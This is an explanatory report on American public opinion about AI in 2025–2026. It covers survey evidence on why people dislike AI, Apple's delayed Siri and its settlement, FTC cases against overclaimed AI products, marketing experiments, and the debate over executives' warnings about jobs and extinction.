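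There is some evidence for a weaker version of the argument, that AI has many critics but most of them do not care much. In March 2026 AI ranked only 30th of 40 issues in importance, according to Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), though it was rising faster than any other. But strong feeling is much more common among critics than among admirers. In the October poll, 15% said AI was extremely bad for them personally and 3% said it was extremely good. Strong opposition to data centers is close to a majority view, with 44% of adults strongly opposed to one in their area in Annenberg's summer survey.

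### Does coverage lead opinion or follow it?

The polls don't show whether people formed these views from the news. To test that directly, researchers would have to score the tone of a fixed set of outlets every month and check whether it became more negative before or after the polls did. A post's view count or a run of angry headlines doesn't measure the tone of coverage as a whole.

The order of events offers some weaker clues. Change Research notes that by mid-2025 large construction projects were visible across the country and local hearings had put them in the news. About two-thirds of voters had heard at least something about data centers by then, and support kept falling afterwards. Awareness came before most of the opposition, but the construction itself could have caused both. In 2026 politicians seem to have followed the public. The Democratic pollster Anna Greenberg called the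 movement "very much a bottom up, organic movement", and Alexander's state representative told him that angry residents had brought the issue to her. Coxon's post reached its enormous audience about six months after opinion on data centers had turned, and Lichtenberg argues that the earlier turn had prepared people to listen.

Annenberg's researchers also compared how much people had heard about AI with how much they had used it. When they considered both together, use predicted a less negative outlook, but having heard more did not. If bad news were the main cause of negative views, people who had heard more should have been more negative than others who used AI equally often. This is only modest evidence against the media explanation, because the survey measured how much people had heard, not whether what they heard was favorable.

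## The reasons people give for disliking AI

The people who marched or booed in 2026 had many reasons, and there were too few of them to represent the country. The best evidence on the wider public's reasons comes from a survey of 5,023 adults that Pew ran in June 2025. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, reported that 57% rated AI's risks to society as high or very high, while 25% rated its benefits that way. In a random half of the sample, the 1,515 people who saw high risks explained the main reason for their rating in their own words.

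Researchers then sorted each reply into one or more categories. The table gives the main results from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025).

| Reason for rating the risks high | Share | Narrower reasons within it |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | Dependence, less thinking or laziness 22%; harm to education, art or artists 4%; people become less human 3%; lost social connection 2%; lost creativity 1% |
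| AI makes information less accurate | 18% | Hard to tell what is real 11%; misinformation 6%; AI mistakes, including hallucinations 3% |
| Humans may lose control of AI | 17% | A takeover by AI 9%; lack of human control 8% |
| Misuse, for example by scammers and hackers | 11% | – |
| Job loss | 9% | – |
| Distrust of AI or tech companies | 9% | AI is unproven 6%; tech companies 2%; the data 1% |
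| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% | Privacy or security 3%; safety 2% |
| Environment | 2% | – |
| Inequality | 2% | – |
| No answer | 16% | – |

Job loss ranks fifth partly because of how Pew grouped the replies. Among the narrower reasons, it ties for fourth with AI taking over, only two points behind bad uses of AI and the difficulty of telling what is real. The order of these reasons is uncertain, because a share near 10% has a margin of error of almost two points in a group of this size. Dependence leads by too much for the grouping or chance to explain.

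Few people named hallucinations, even though accuracy of information ranks second. Most replies in that category were about convincing fakes and deliberate falsehoods, which are a problem even when the software works as its user intended. Mistakes were named by 3%, and 6% called AI unproven. Some of the 6% may have had errors in mind, but counting all of them would bring the total to 9% at most.

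None of Pew's categories covers advertising or exaggerated promises. That is weak evidence against marketing as a cause, because people tired of hype are unlikely to call it a risk to society. Pew also asked 421 people who rated AI's benefits as low to explain why, and their answers were similar. Dependence was the most common reason, at 27%, while 7% cited job loss and 3% cited AI mistakes. The main difference was that 9% said they simply disliked AI or found it unnecessary.

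### Why a list produces so much more fear

Closed questions give a very different impression. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The shares were 65% for AI eliminating many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make decisions without it, 54% for rising economic inequality and 33% for human extinction. Together, these figures mean that respondents rated an average of nearly three of the five risks as high.

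The type of question matters more than the 16 months between the two surveys. Pew's 2025 survey included both types on nearly the same subject. When Pew asked all respondents how concerned they were that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, 51% were extremely or very concerned. Without a prompt, 22% of the people who saw high risks mentioned dependence or laziness, which is about one in eight of all adults. Roughly four times as many people therefore expressed the concern when Pew named it, in the same week.

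The gap is much wider for other fears. In August 2024, 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), but the 9% who volunteered job loss in 2025 were only about 5% of all adults. The gap is largest for privacy. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported that 63% of voters in the April Fox News poll thought AI hurt privacy, while about 2% of adults volunteered privacy or security as a reason in 2025.

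Such gaps have several causes. To answer an open question, a person has to think of a fear, judge it the main one and put it into words. A list supplies the fears, and people can agree with as many as they like. Closed questions also tend to ask whether something is likely, not whether it is why the person dislikes AI. In the October poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 73% saw a high risk of hacking, so at least 16% of Americans saw that risk without calling AI bad for society.

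People mention AI even less when they aren't asked about it. Every month Gallup asks a random sample of adults to name the country's most important problem. From January to July 2026, no more than 1% in any month named advances in computers or technology, and between 1% and 3% named unemployment or jobs, whatever the cause (Gallup, 2026). In July, 28% named the government or poor leadership.

An open question is thus a good way to find out which fears people already have, and it gives roughly a minimum for how many hold each one, while a closed question gives something closer to a maximum. Neither measures how much a fear contributes to dislike of AI. In the October poll, majorities of every age, party and income group saw a high risk to jobs. Such a widely shared fear may help explain why the country as a whole is negative about AI, but it can't easily explain why some people are much more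 negative than others.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* examined which worries go together with a negative opinion of AI. In December 2025, a version of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, interviewed 80,508 volunteers among its users in 159 countries and then sorted their answers. Unreliability, including hallucinations, was the most common worry, at 27%, followed by jobs and the economy at 22%. But worry about jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of a person's overall opinion of AI. The Salata Institute's findings on electricity bills and data centers show a similar mismatch.

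Anthropic's result is still a correlation, and it comes from people who like AI enough to have an account, two-thirds of whom viewed it positively. But it does show why counting how often people give each reason is not enough. Users may tolerate frequent errors, while the smaller number who worry about their livelihood turn against the technology.

### How the ranking has changed

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*. Job loss was the most common reason, given by 19% of them, followed by privacy, surveillance or hacking (16%) and the loss of human connections and qualities (12%). Overreliance on AI was cited by 7%, and the technology's failures and flaws by 6%.

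The apparent halving of fear for jobs between 2021 and 2025 is misleading because the two surveys put the question to different groups. Among all adults, the share citing job loss fell from about 7% to about 5%, while the share citing dependence rose from about 3% to about 13%. More people were worried by 2025, and most of the newly worried gave reasons other than job loss. If the 2021 answers are grouped as Pew grouped them in 2025, overreliance and the loss of human qualities were together cited by as much as 19% of those asked, level with job loss.

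Some of the change reflects what people understood "AI" to mean in each year. Much of the 2021 survey was about police use of facial recognition, social media algorithms and driverless cars, which could explain the worry about surveillance. In 2025, 11% named trouble telling what is real, a concern that fits software that produces text and pictures on request.

It is harder to say whether the order has changed again in 2026. Pew has so far released only closed questions from its June 2026 survey, in which the share of adults expecting fewer jobs had risen to 71%. The closest thing to an update is two sets of open answers from late 2025, one from Anthropic and one from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). *How Teens Use and View AI* surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and asked the 26% who expected AI to harm society, roughly 380 teenagers, to explain why.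 The next table compares these answers with Pew's earlier ones.

| Reason | Adults more concerned than excited, 2021 | Adults who rated the risks high, 2025 | Teenagers who expected harm to society, 2025 | Claude users worldwide, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence or lost thinking skills | 7% | 22% | 34% | 16% |
| Job loss | 19% | 9% | 25% | 22% |
| Errors and unreliability | 6% | 3% | not reported | 27% |
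| Misinformation or trouble telling what is real | not reported | 11% real or fake, 6% misinformation | about 10% | 14% |
| Privacy | 16%, with surveillance and hacking | 3% | not reported | 13% |
| Misuse | 8% | 11% | about 10%, with AI as a threat | 13% |

Claude users raised 2.3 concerns each on average, which pushes up every figure in their column, and the categories don't match exactly from one study to the next. Dependence still leads in both American groups from 2025. Job loss ranks much higher among teenagers than it did among adults a few months before. Given the rise in Pew's closed question, job loss has probably climbed among adults too, though nothing here suggests that it has overtaken dependence. Errors come first only among people who use a chatbot and have agreed to talk about it. Most of the users who complained of unreliability had experienced it themselves, while most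 of those who feared economic displacement expected it to happen.

### Objections that a better product would not remove

Better AI may not end the backlash, because some people fear becoming dependent on it, and a chatbot that was never wrong would give people even more reason to let it do their thinking. In Pew's 2025 survey, 53% of adults expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16% expected it to make them better. For forming meaningful relationships, 50% expected AI to make people worse and 5% better. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, with 61% expecting harm to creativity and 58% to relationships, compared with 42% and 40% of people 65 and older. Kennedy and colleagues collected these answers just as concern among young adults was starting to rise for the second time.

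The fear has some basis in experience. Nearly half of the Claude users who worried about losing their ability to think had seen it happen, and teachers and other educators were at least two and a half times as likely as the average user to report seeing it. The research is at an early stage. *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z's trust in AI* (Stewart and Tanner, 2026) cites an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people who wrote essays with a chatbot remembered less of their own work. It also cites a survey of 319 office workers in which those with more confidence in generative AI tended to think less critically, though it could equally be that people who think less critically trust AI more.

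Some people object to AI's involvement even when they like the result. Pew asked half of its 2025 sample to imagine a painting they really liked and then learning that AI had made it. In response, 49% said they would like the painting less and 3% said they would like it more. Of those who imagined a helpful customer service agent, 41% would feel worse about the experience if they learned the agent was a chatbot, and 71% would think less of a political candidate if AI had written a speech they liked. Each scenario starts with something people like, so disappointment with quality can't be the main explanation. However, people were predicting their own reactions, and about half said nothing would change for the painting or the customer service.

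Another common complaint is lack of control. In their open answers, people mostly meant humanity's control over a powerful technology. Pew's closed questions were about control over AI in a person's own life. In response, 57% said they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, while 13% said they had a great deal or quite a bit. The share who wanted more control over how it is used rose from 55% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Only 17% were comfortable with the control they had. Lack of control may be one reason dislike can grow along with use, since not everyone who uses AI has chosen to.

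The use of creators' work without permission, which started the earliest protests, hardly appears in these surveys. Pew's nearest category, harm to education, art or artists, drew 4%, and 4% of Claude users raised intellectual property or data rights. Many people may not know about it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) gave 960 Americans from an online panel short scenarios about a fictional chatbot, including one in which it reproduced long passages from a paywalled news article. Participants widely recognized faults that show up in a chatbot's answers, such as hallucinations, but often missed those that start earlier, such as the way developers collect data. The low survey figures are therefore poor evidence that the public approves of using work without permission, though they do suggest that the issue isn't driving opinion outside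 the creative trades.

Concentration of wealth is also a worry that few people raise themselves (2%) but many choose from a list (54%). In the October 2026 poll, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of AI increasing inequality, but the figures were similar across income levels, so politics seems to shape this fear more than personal finances do. Stewart and Tanner of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, argue that much of young people's hostility is left over from earlier disappointments with social media and the companies behind it. They cite an analysis from 2023, when chatbots were still new, which found that the youngest Americans had lost confidence in big technology firms faster than any other age group. If they are right, AI companies would have faced part of the backlash whatever their products did. Only 2% of Pew's respondents gave distrust of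 tech companies as their main reason, but Pew had asked about the technology's risks, so people had little reason to mention the companies that sell it.

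## Advertising that promised too much

None of the reasons that Pew's respondents gave in their own words in 2025 had to do with advertising. Marketing could still have shaped what people think of AI without their knowing it, and people complain about it in several ways. Some companies make false claims about what a product can do or when buyers will get it. Some describe a product as AI when AI plays little part in it, which critics call AI washing. (They use the same term for layoffs that a company wrongly blames on AI.) Both are overclaims about something on sale, unlike an executive's prediction that AI will destroy jobs.

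Companies also add AI features that users never asked for, and they use AI to make advertisements. Many people dislike both practices, but an added feature can work exactly as described and an AI-made advertisement can be truthful, so neither is an overclaim.

If overclaims caused the backlash, sellers must be overselling AI products, people must be noticing, and noticing must be turning them against AI in general. The last step does not necessarily follow, because someone who feels cheated by a phone maker can buy a different phone.

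### Apple's missing Siri

The clearest overclaim to reach a mass audience concerned Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones. In the summer of 2024 Apple began promoting Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that included a far more capable Siri. The new Siri would draw on the user's messages and emails, understand what was on the screen and carry out tasks across several apps. A September advertisement, described in Axios' *Apple sued for false advertising over Apple Intelligence*, showed the actor Bella Ramsey using some of these abilities. According to CTV News, the later lawsuit cited a Morgan Stanley survey which found that potential iPhone buyers looked forward to the improved Siri more than any other feature.

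On March 7, 2025, Apple admitted that the new Siri was late. "It's going to take us longer than we thought," the company told reporters, promising the features "in the coming year" (Axios, *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri*, 2025). The software developer Willison (2025) quoted a Bloomberg report on a staff meeting at which the manager in charge of Siri explained the decision. The features, which Apple had advertised half a year earlier, worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time, he said.

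Apple removed the Ramsey advertisement from YouTube, and on March 19 buyers filed a class action, a lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position. The National Advertising Division, which polices American advertising on the industry's behalf, was already looking into Apple's claims. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025), the division objected to the words "Available Now" at the top of a web page listing features such as image generation and a link between Siri and ChatGPT. Apple released those features in stages between October 2024 and March 2025, and the division found that Apple's small-print footnotes did not make the delay clear enough.

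The division never ruled on the new Siri, because Apple had already changed its claims and permanently withdrawn a video demonstration. CTV News nonetheless reported that the division had found that Apple falsely suggested the new Siri was available. Apple disagreed with the finding on the features it had since released, but said it would follow the recommendations.

On May 5, 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million to end the lawsuit. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) covers about 36 million phones: the iPhone 15 Pro, the 15 Pro Max and every iPhone 16 model bought in the United States between June 10, 2024, and March 29, 2025. Apple denies wrongdoing in the agreement, and the judge made no finding on the merits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Buyers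 who file a claim should get about $25 a phone, and no more than $95. The court has since moved the final approval hearing up from September 2027 to February 2027, according to PhoneArena's *You might receive your share of Apple's $250M settlement earlier than expected*.

Apple (2026) released the new Siri as a test version on September 14, 2026, with the three promised abilities, 18 months after admitting the delay. Users had to join a waitlist and needed an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, according to MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026), so the phones in the settlement qualify. Apple had argued during the case that any harm to buyers disappears once the company delivers the features. But someone who bought a phone for the new Siri in September 2024 still waited two years for it, and no court has ruled on Apple's argument because the parties settled.

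### What regulators have pursued

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has brought or resolved more than a dozen cases involving AI since late 2024, according to *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering*, a May 2026 review by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The table shows six of them, with some details from *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026).

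| Seller | What it offered | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv Technologies | Security scanners that find weapons and ignore harmless belongings | The company had no adequate support for the claim | Customers could cancel their contracts (November 2024) |
| DoNotPay | A "robot lawyer" as good as a human one | No lawyer had tested its work | $193,000 (February 2025) |
| Workado | A detector of AI-written text with more than 98% accuracy | It was 53% accurate | Accuracy claims now need reliable evidence (2025) |
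| Growth Cave | Software that runs almost all of an online course business | Users did most of the work by hand | Judgment of nearly $50 million (January 2026) |
| Air AI | A system that replaces customer service staff and earns its buyers money | The earnings and performance claims had no support | $18 million judgment and a ban on selling business opportunities (March 2026) |
| Cox Media Group and two smaller firms | AI that listens to conversations near phones and other devices to target advertisements | They resold email lists bought from data brokers | $930,000 in total (August 2026) |

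Workado's detector sorted text into two kinds, so random guessing would have been right half the time on an even mix. Growth Cave and Cox Media are cases of AI washing, since the FTC said that the software did little of what the sellers claimed. The FTC (2026) finalized the Cox Media orders on August 27. That case is unusual because the false claim was more alarming than the truth. Anyone who believed the pitch would have concluded that AI was eavesdropping on them. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026), the FTC said the companies would have broken the law even if the service had worked.

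In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, charged two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, with misrepresenting their use of AI and collected $400,000 in penalties. Loeb & Loeb also note that Google removed a demonstration of its Gemini chatbot from public view after the National Advertising Division asked about it.

The Trump administration has told the FTC not to burden AI developers, but it has not stopped the agency from pursuing false claims. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, reasoning that a tool is not illegal merely because someone might misuse it. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which a wrong answer from an AI system is not in itself deceptive, but a company can break the law by misrepresenting how often wrong answers occur. DiResta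 describes the result as less enforcement against AI tools themselves and continued enforcement against lies about them.

Some sellers of AI do overclaim, although most of these cases were settled without a trial. It is unclear how common overclaiming is, because regulators choose which cases to bring. More than a dozen cases in two years could reflect a rare problem or a small part of a common one. Several of the sellers targeted small businesses and people hoping to start one, so most Americans have probably never dealt with them. Apple is the exception, because its advertisements ran on television and across the internet.

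### Most people don't think AI is overhyped

If people had noticed a great deal of exaggeration, many of them should think AI is less important than they have been told. In a Pew survey from June 2025, three months after Apple admitted its delay, Kennedy and colleagues found that 21% of adults thought people had made AI a bigger deal than it really is. Another 36% thought people had made it a smaller deal, 36% thought people had described it about right, and 5% had heard nothing about it.

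Only 21% of adults found AI overhyped, which is strong evidence against the idea that the public sees AI as mostly hype. In the same survey, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Even if that group included everyone who found AI overhyped, 29% of adults would still have been more concerned than excited without finding it overhyped. That is more than half of the concerned group, and the true share is probably higher, since some of the 21% must have been relaxed about AI or had mixed feelings.

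It is weaker evidence about advertising, because Pew asked people to consider everything they had heard or read about AI, including news stories, warnings from scientists and conversations at work. A person can expect AI to transform medicine and still dismiss an "AI-powered" toothbrush as hype. The 36% who said "smaller" are also hard to interpret, since some may be enthusiasts who think others are missing out, and others may think that the dangers get too little attention. The answers therefore don't show how many people have noticed a particular false claim, only that such claims have not persuaded most people that AI as a whole is oversold.

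Buyers have until December 21, 2026, to file a claim in the Apple settlement, according to AARP (2026). Even before lawyers' fees, the fund can pay $25 on no more than 10 million of the 36 million phones. The number of claims will be only a weak sign of how disappointed buyers were, because many who felt misled will ignore the notice and many who never cared about Siri will file.

Pew's surveys of August 2024 and June 2025 give some idea of whether the Siri affair turned people against AI in general, because Apple's advertising campaign, its admission of the delay and the first lawsuit all fell wholly or mostly between them. Concern about AI barely changed among adults as a whole. It rose by eight points among adults under 30, so an effect on young people is possible. But their concern rose by another eight points over the following year, when the Siri delay was out of the news until the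 settlement, so something other than Siri was probably worrying them.

### When the words "artificial intelligence" put buyers off

The best-known experiments on how people react to AI in marketing are six that Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu published in 2024. According to Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*, the researchers showed two groups of American adults descriptions of a product or service, such as a smart television. The descriptions were identical except that only one group's included the term "artificial intelligence". People who saw the term said they were less likely to buy. The result held across eight categories of products and services, in a project with more than 1,000 participants.

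The researchers traced the drop to lower emotional trust, a feeling of ease and security in relying on something rather than a reasoned judgment that it works. They asked participants about this feeling and their intention to buy, and found that the loss of trust statistically accounted for the loss of interest. The effect was stronger for purchases that people consider risky, such as medical devices, financial services and expensive electronics. The explanation is less secure than the drop itself because the researchers controlled who saw the term but only measured trust. Someone who has already lost interest in a television may report trusting it less for that reason.

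Pierre, Wang and Zambrano Rodriguez, in *Exploring the influence of ‘artificial intelligence’ mentions in advertising and persuasion knowledge*, tested the same idea with advertisements and got mixed results. In their first experiment, 303 people saw an advertisement for an invented brand. Those whose version mentioned AI found it more manipulative and were less inclined to buy. In the second experiment, with 306 people, mentioning AI made people more inclined to buy. The researchers suggest that well-known brands may benefit from mentioning AI. This is plausible but untested, because neither experiment randomly assigned people to a famous or an unknown brand.

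These effects could be small and still be detected. With about 150 people in each group, a difference passes the usual statistical test once it reaches roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw the AI version would be less willing to buy than a randomly chosen person who saw the plain version about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the term made no difference. Cicek's experiments were probably smaller on average, so their effects had to be somewhat larger to pass the test. Small experiments that find an effect also tend to exaggerate it, which is a reason to be cautious about the size until someone repeats them with many more people.

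In the Apple lawsuit, by contrast, a survey commissioned by the plaintiffs suggested that the marketing of the new Siri had raised the price people would pay for an iPhone by 5.5%. Loeb & Loeb report that the plaintiffs multiplied this by 37 million phones at an average of about $1,110 each to reach $2.26 billion in damages, nine times what Apple agreed to pay. The plaintiffs had every reason to want a high number, but the result fits the second experiment by Pierre and colleagues, since few brands are better known than Apple. It may also matter that Apple advertised specific things Siri would do, while Cicek's team added only a term. Cicek advised companies to describe a product's benefits and avoid "AI buzzwords".

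The experiments have a more basic problem as evidence that overclaims caused the backlash. The descriptions that Cicek's team wrote didn't exaggerate anything. If the words "artificial intelligence" alone make a television less attractive, people must have already distrusted AI, so the experiments show dislike of AI hurting a product. Marketing could have caused the backlash only if disappointing products also made people dislike AI as a whole. A better test would show people an exaggerated claim, let them discover that it was false, and then ask what they think of AI. The first experiment by Pierre and colleagues comes closest because it measured perceived manipulation, but it linked this to people's interest in buying the product, not to their opinion of the technology.

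### Features nobody asked for

In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the country's consumer regulator, took Microsoft to court over its AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft had added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 office software and raised the subscription price. The commission alleged that Microsoft had led about 2.7 million customers to believe they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel, without telling them about a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price. The case did not depend on whether Copilot worked, and a subscriber could have found it useful and still resented having to pay for it.

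Many people would probably accept some AI features if they had a choice. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 73% said they would let AI help with their day-to-day activities at least a little, though only 13% would let it help a lot. The remaining 27% would not let it help at all, so for them a bundled assistant is clutter that could also raise the price. The wish for more control over AI grew between 2024 and 2025, but overall concern about it stayed level, which suggests that unwanted features were not making the country as a whole more worried, though they may have annoyed people who were already wary.

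### Advertisements made with AI

Far more people have seen AI-made advertisements than have bought a phone with a missing feature. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising*, based on its 2026 survey with Bentley University, found that 79% of adults had seen an advertisement in the past 30 days that they thought was made by AI. Some of them must have been wrong, and people surely miss some AI-made advertisements too. Even so, advertising exposes people who have never used a chatbot to generative AI, or to what looks like it.

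Nearly half of adults (49%) viewed businesses' use of AI to create advertisements negatively, while 19% viewed it positively and 32% were neutral. Fewer adults (39%) told Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, so some people dislike this use of AI without condemning AI as a whole.

Adults object most to AI taking the place of people in advertisements. If a business clearly discloses its use of AI, 75% of adults find it acceptable for employees to brainstorm or write early drafts of an advertisement with AI, and 53% accept AI making the final text, images or video. But 62% call it unacceptable to create people or voices with AI, even with disclosure. This objection has little to do with accuracy, since a synthetic actor can read a truthful script.

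Opinions of AI-made advertisements closely follow opinions of AI itself. Adults under 30 are the most hostile to the advertisements, with 66% viewing them negatively. The share drops to 51% among people between 30 and 44 and to 38% in the 45–59 group, then climbs back to 46% from age 60 on. Pew's figures on concern about AI are also lowest in late middle age and higher among the oldest adults. Opinions of AI and of the advertisements are similarly divided by party, with 59% of Democrats, 49% of independents and 36% of Republicans viewing the advertisements negatively. A simple explanation is that people who already dislike AI also dislike seeing it in advertisements. Some people may have come to dislike AI because of the advertisements they saw, but for advertisements to be a main source of the dislike, they would have to affect young adults and Democrats far more than everyone else.

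## AI companies' warnings about their own technology

Critics accuse AI companies of advertising their products by warning how dangerous or disruptive they are, which the critics call fear-based marketing. Apple's customers made nearly the opposite complaint, that the new Siri did less than its advertising promised. Predictions that AI will destroy millions of jobs, or even end human life, frighten the public, but critics argue that they also suggest to investors and business customers that the technology is extraordinarily powerful.

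*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that warnings about extinction help AI companies raise money. The companies need enormous sums, so they have to persuade investors that they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and the ability to wipe out humanity makes it sound that powerful. Serazio, a communication scholar at Boston College, thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues more bluntly that predictions of disaster attract press coverage and impress investors.

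### Can AI be both overhyped and frightening?

Some critics complain that AI is weaker than its sellers claim, and others that its sellers use fear as marketing by presenting it as a threat. A critic who doesn't believe the threat can consistently make both complaints, as Jones (2026) does in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug. He calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology's power, and treats predictions of extinction as the same sort of unsupported claim as Mark Zuckerberg's promise that people would soon work and shop in a virtual world.

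People who take the threat seriously can also be consistent. They might find today's chatbots unreliable and fear later ones, or expect employers to replace staff with software that does the work badly. But nobody can consistently believe that AI isn't good enough to do office work and that it will do most office work well within a year or two.

People who believe the warnings may come to fear AI, while those who see them as a sales pitch may come to distrust the companies instead, and either reaction could feed the backlash. Disbelief seems to be less common. Only about a fifth of adults thought AI was overhyped in Pew's June 2025 survey, which asked about everything they had heard about AI, including warnings. If the warnings turned many people against AI, it was probably mainly because people believed them.

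### What the executives said

In 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell, Altman told a conference that AI would "probably most likely" lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime, according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*. In 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful AI.

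The best-known warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released on May 30, 2023. Its single sentence ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

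The most quoted warning about jobs came from Amodei on May 28, 2025. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He urged companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming.

About a year later, several executives changed their tone. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* described the reversals of Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and CTV News covered Altman's in more detail. Amodei softened his position in May 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*) but hardened it again in June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*).

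| Executive | Warning about jobs | Statements in May and June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop" (The Atlantic, 2023) | AI will not cause a "jobs apocalypse", and his intuitions about entry-level office jobs were "just off" (conference in Sydney, late May) |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months (Financial Times, early 2026) | He meant tasks, and a job can survive the automation of some of its tasks (The Verge, June) |
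| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go (Axios, May 2025); AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" (essay, January 2026) | If AI does 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and produce about ten times as much (press briefing, May 5); lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" (June) |

Amodei based his softer statement on the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI makes legal work cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that lawyers stay busy. But he added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption" before the economy adjusted.

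By April 2026 the companies had begun to criticize each other. That month Amodei repeated his fear of a "serious employment crisis" right after Anthropic unveiled a model that it offered only to a few partners because of its power. Altman, a direct competitor who had signed the extinction statement himself, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. In the same month OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the public talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible", as Angelo reported. A year earlier Lehane had wanted the industry to "really be straight up" about which groups of workers might lose out.

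### Sincere, self-serving or wrong?

Amodei says that AI's producers have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He asks critics who accuse him of hype to consider what happens if the warnings are right. He also suggested to Axios that the government could redistribute perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue, and pointed out that this would be against his own financial interest. That is weak evidence of sincerity, because the suggestion costs him nothing unless lawmakers adopt it.

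The history of the warnings suggests that they are not just marketing. Altman made his 2015 remark years before ChatGPT existed, so it can't have been an advertisement for it. The academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement alongside the executives. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and having just resigned, he had less reason than most to promote the company.

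None of this refutes Serazio's argument, since even a sincere warning can make a company look valuable. There are also signs of a commercial motive. Amodei gave his 2025 interview after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's newest models. Steve Dowling, who co-hosts a podcast on corporate communication, described executives' predictions as "part fundraising" in Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric*.

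But AI companies don't seem to use fear in their paid advertisements. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. The commercials encourage people to let AI organize a book club or write a child's fan letter. If fear sells AI, it must work on investors and business customers, and the argument that it does is based mainly on how much money the industry needs. Stronger evidence would have to come from those investors and customers, such as a finding that companies whose executives issued warnings raised money more easily than similar companies that didn't.

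Others in the industry think the warnings about jobs are wrong. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in May 2026 that blaming AI for job losses was "just too lazy", according to CTV News. He asked how companies could have been laying people off because of AI two years earlier, when it had become useful only six months before. Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so Huang has a commercial interest in keeping the public calm. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, is harder to dismiss because he contradicts his own chief executive, Dario Amodei. In July 2026 he wrote that AI had not significantly affected the US labor market and that he did not expect it to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. But Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it is too early to call it false.

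Some observers are more suspicious of the reassurances than of the warnings. The change of tone came as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public and polls were showing widespread hostility to AI. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei softened his language in May either because new evidence had changed his mind or because talk of a "bloodbath" had become too damaging while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court.

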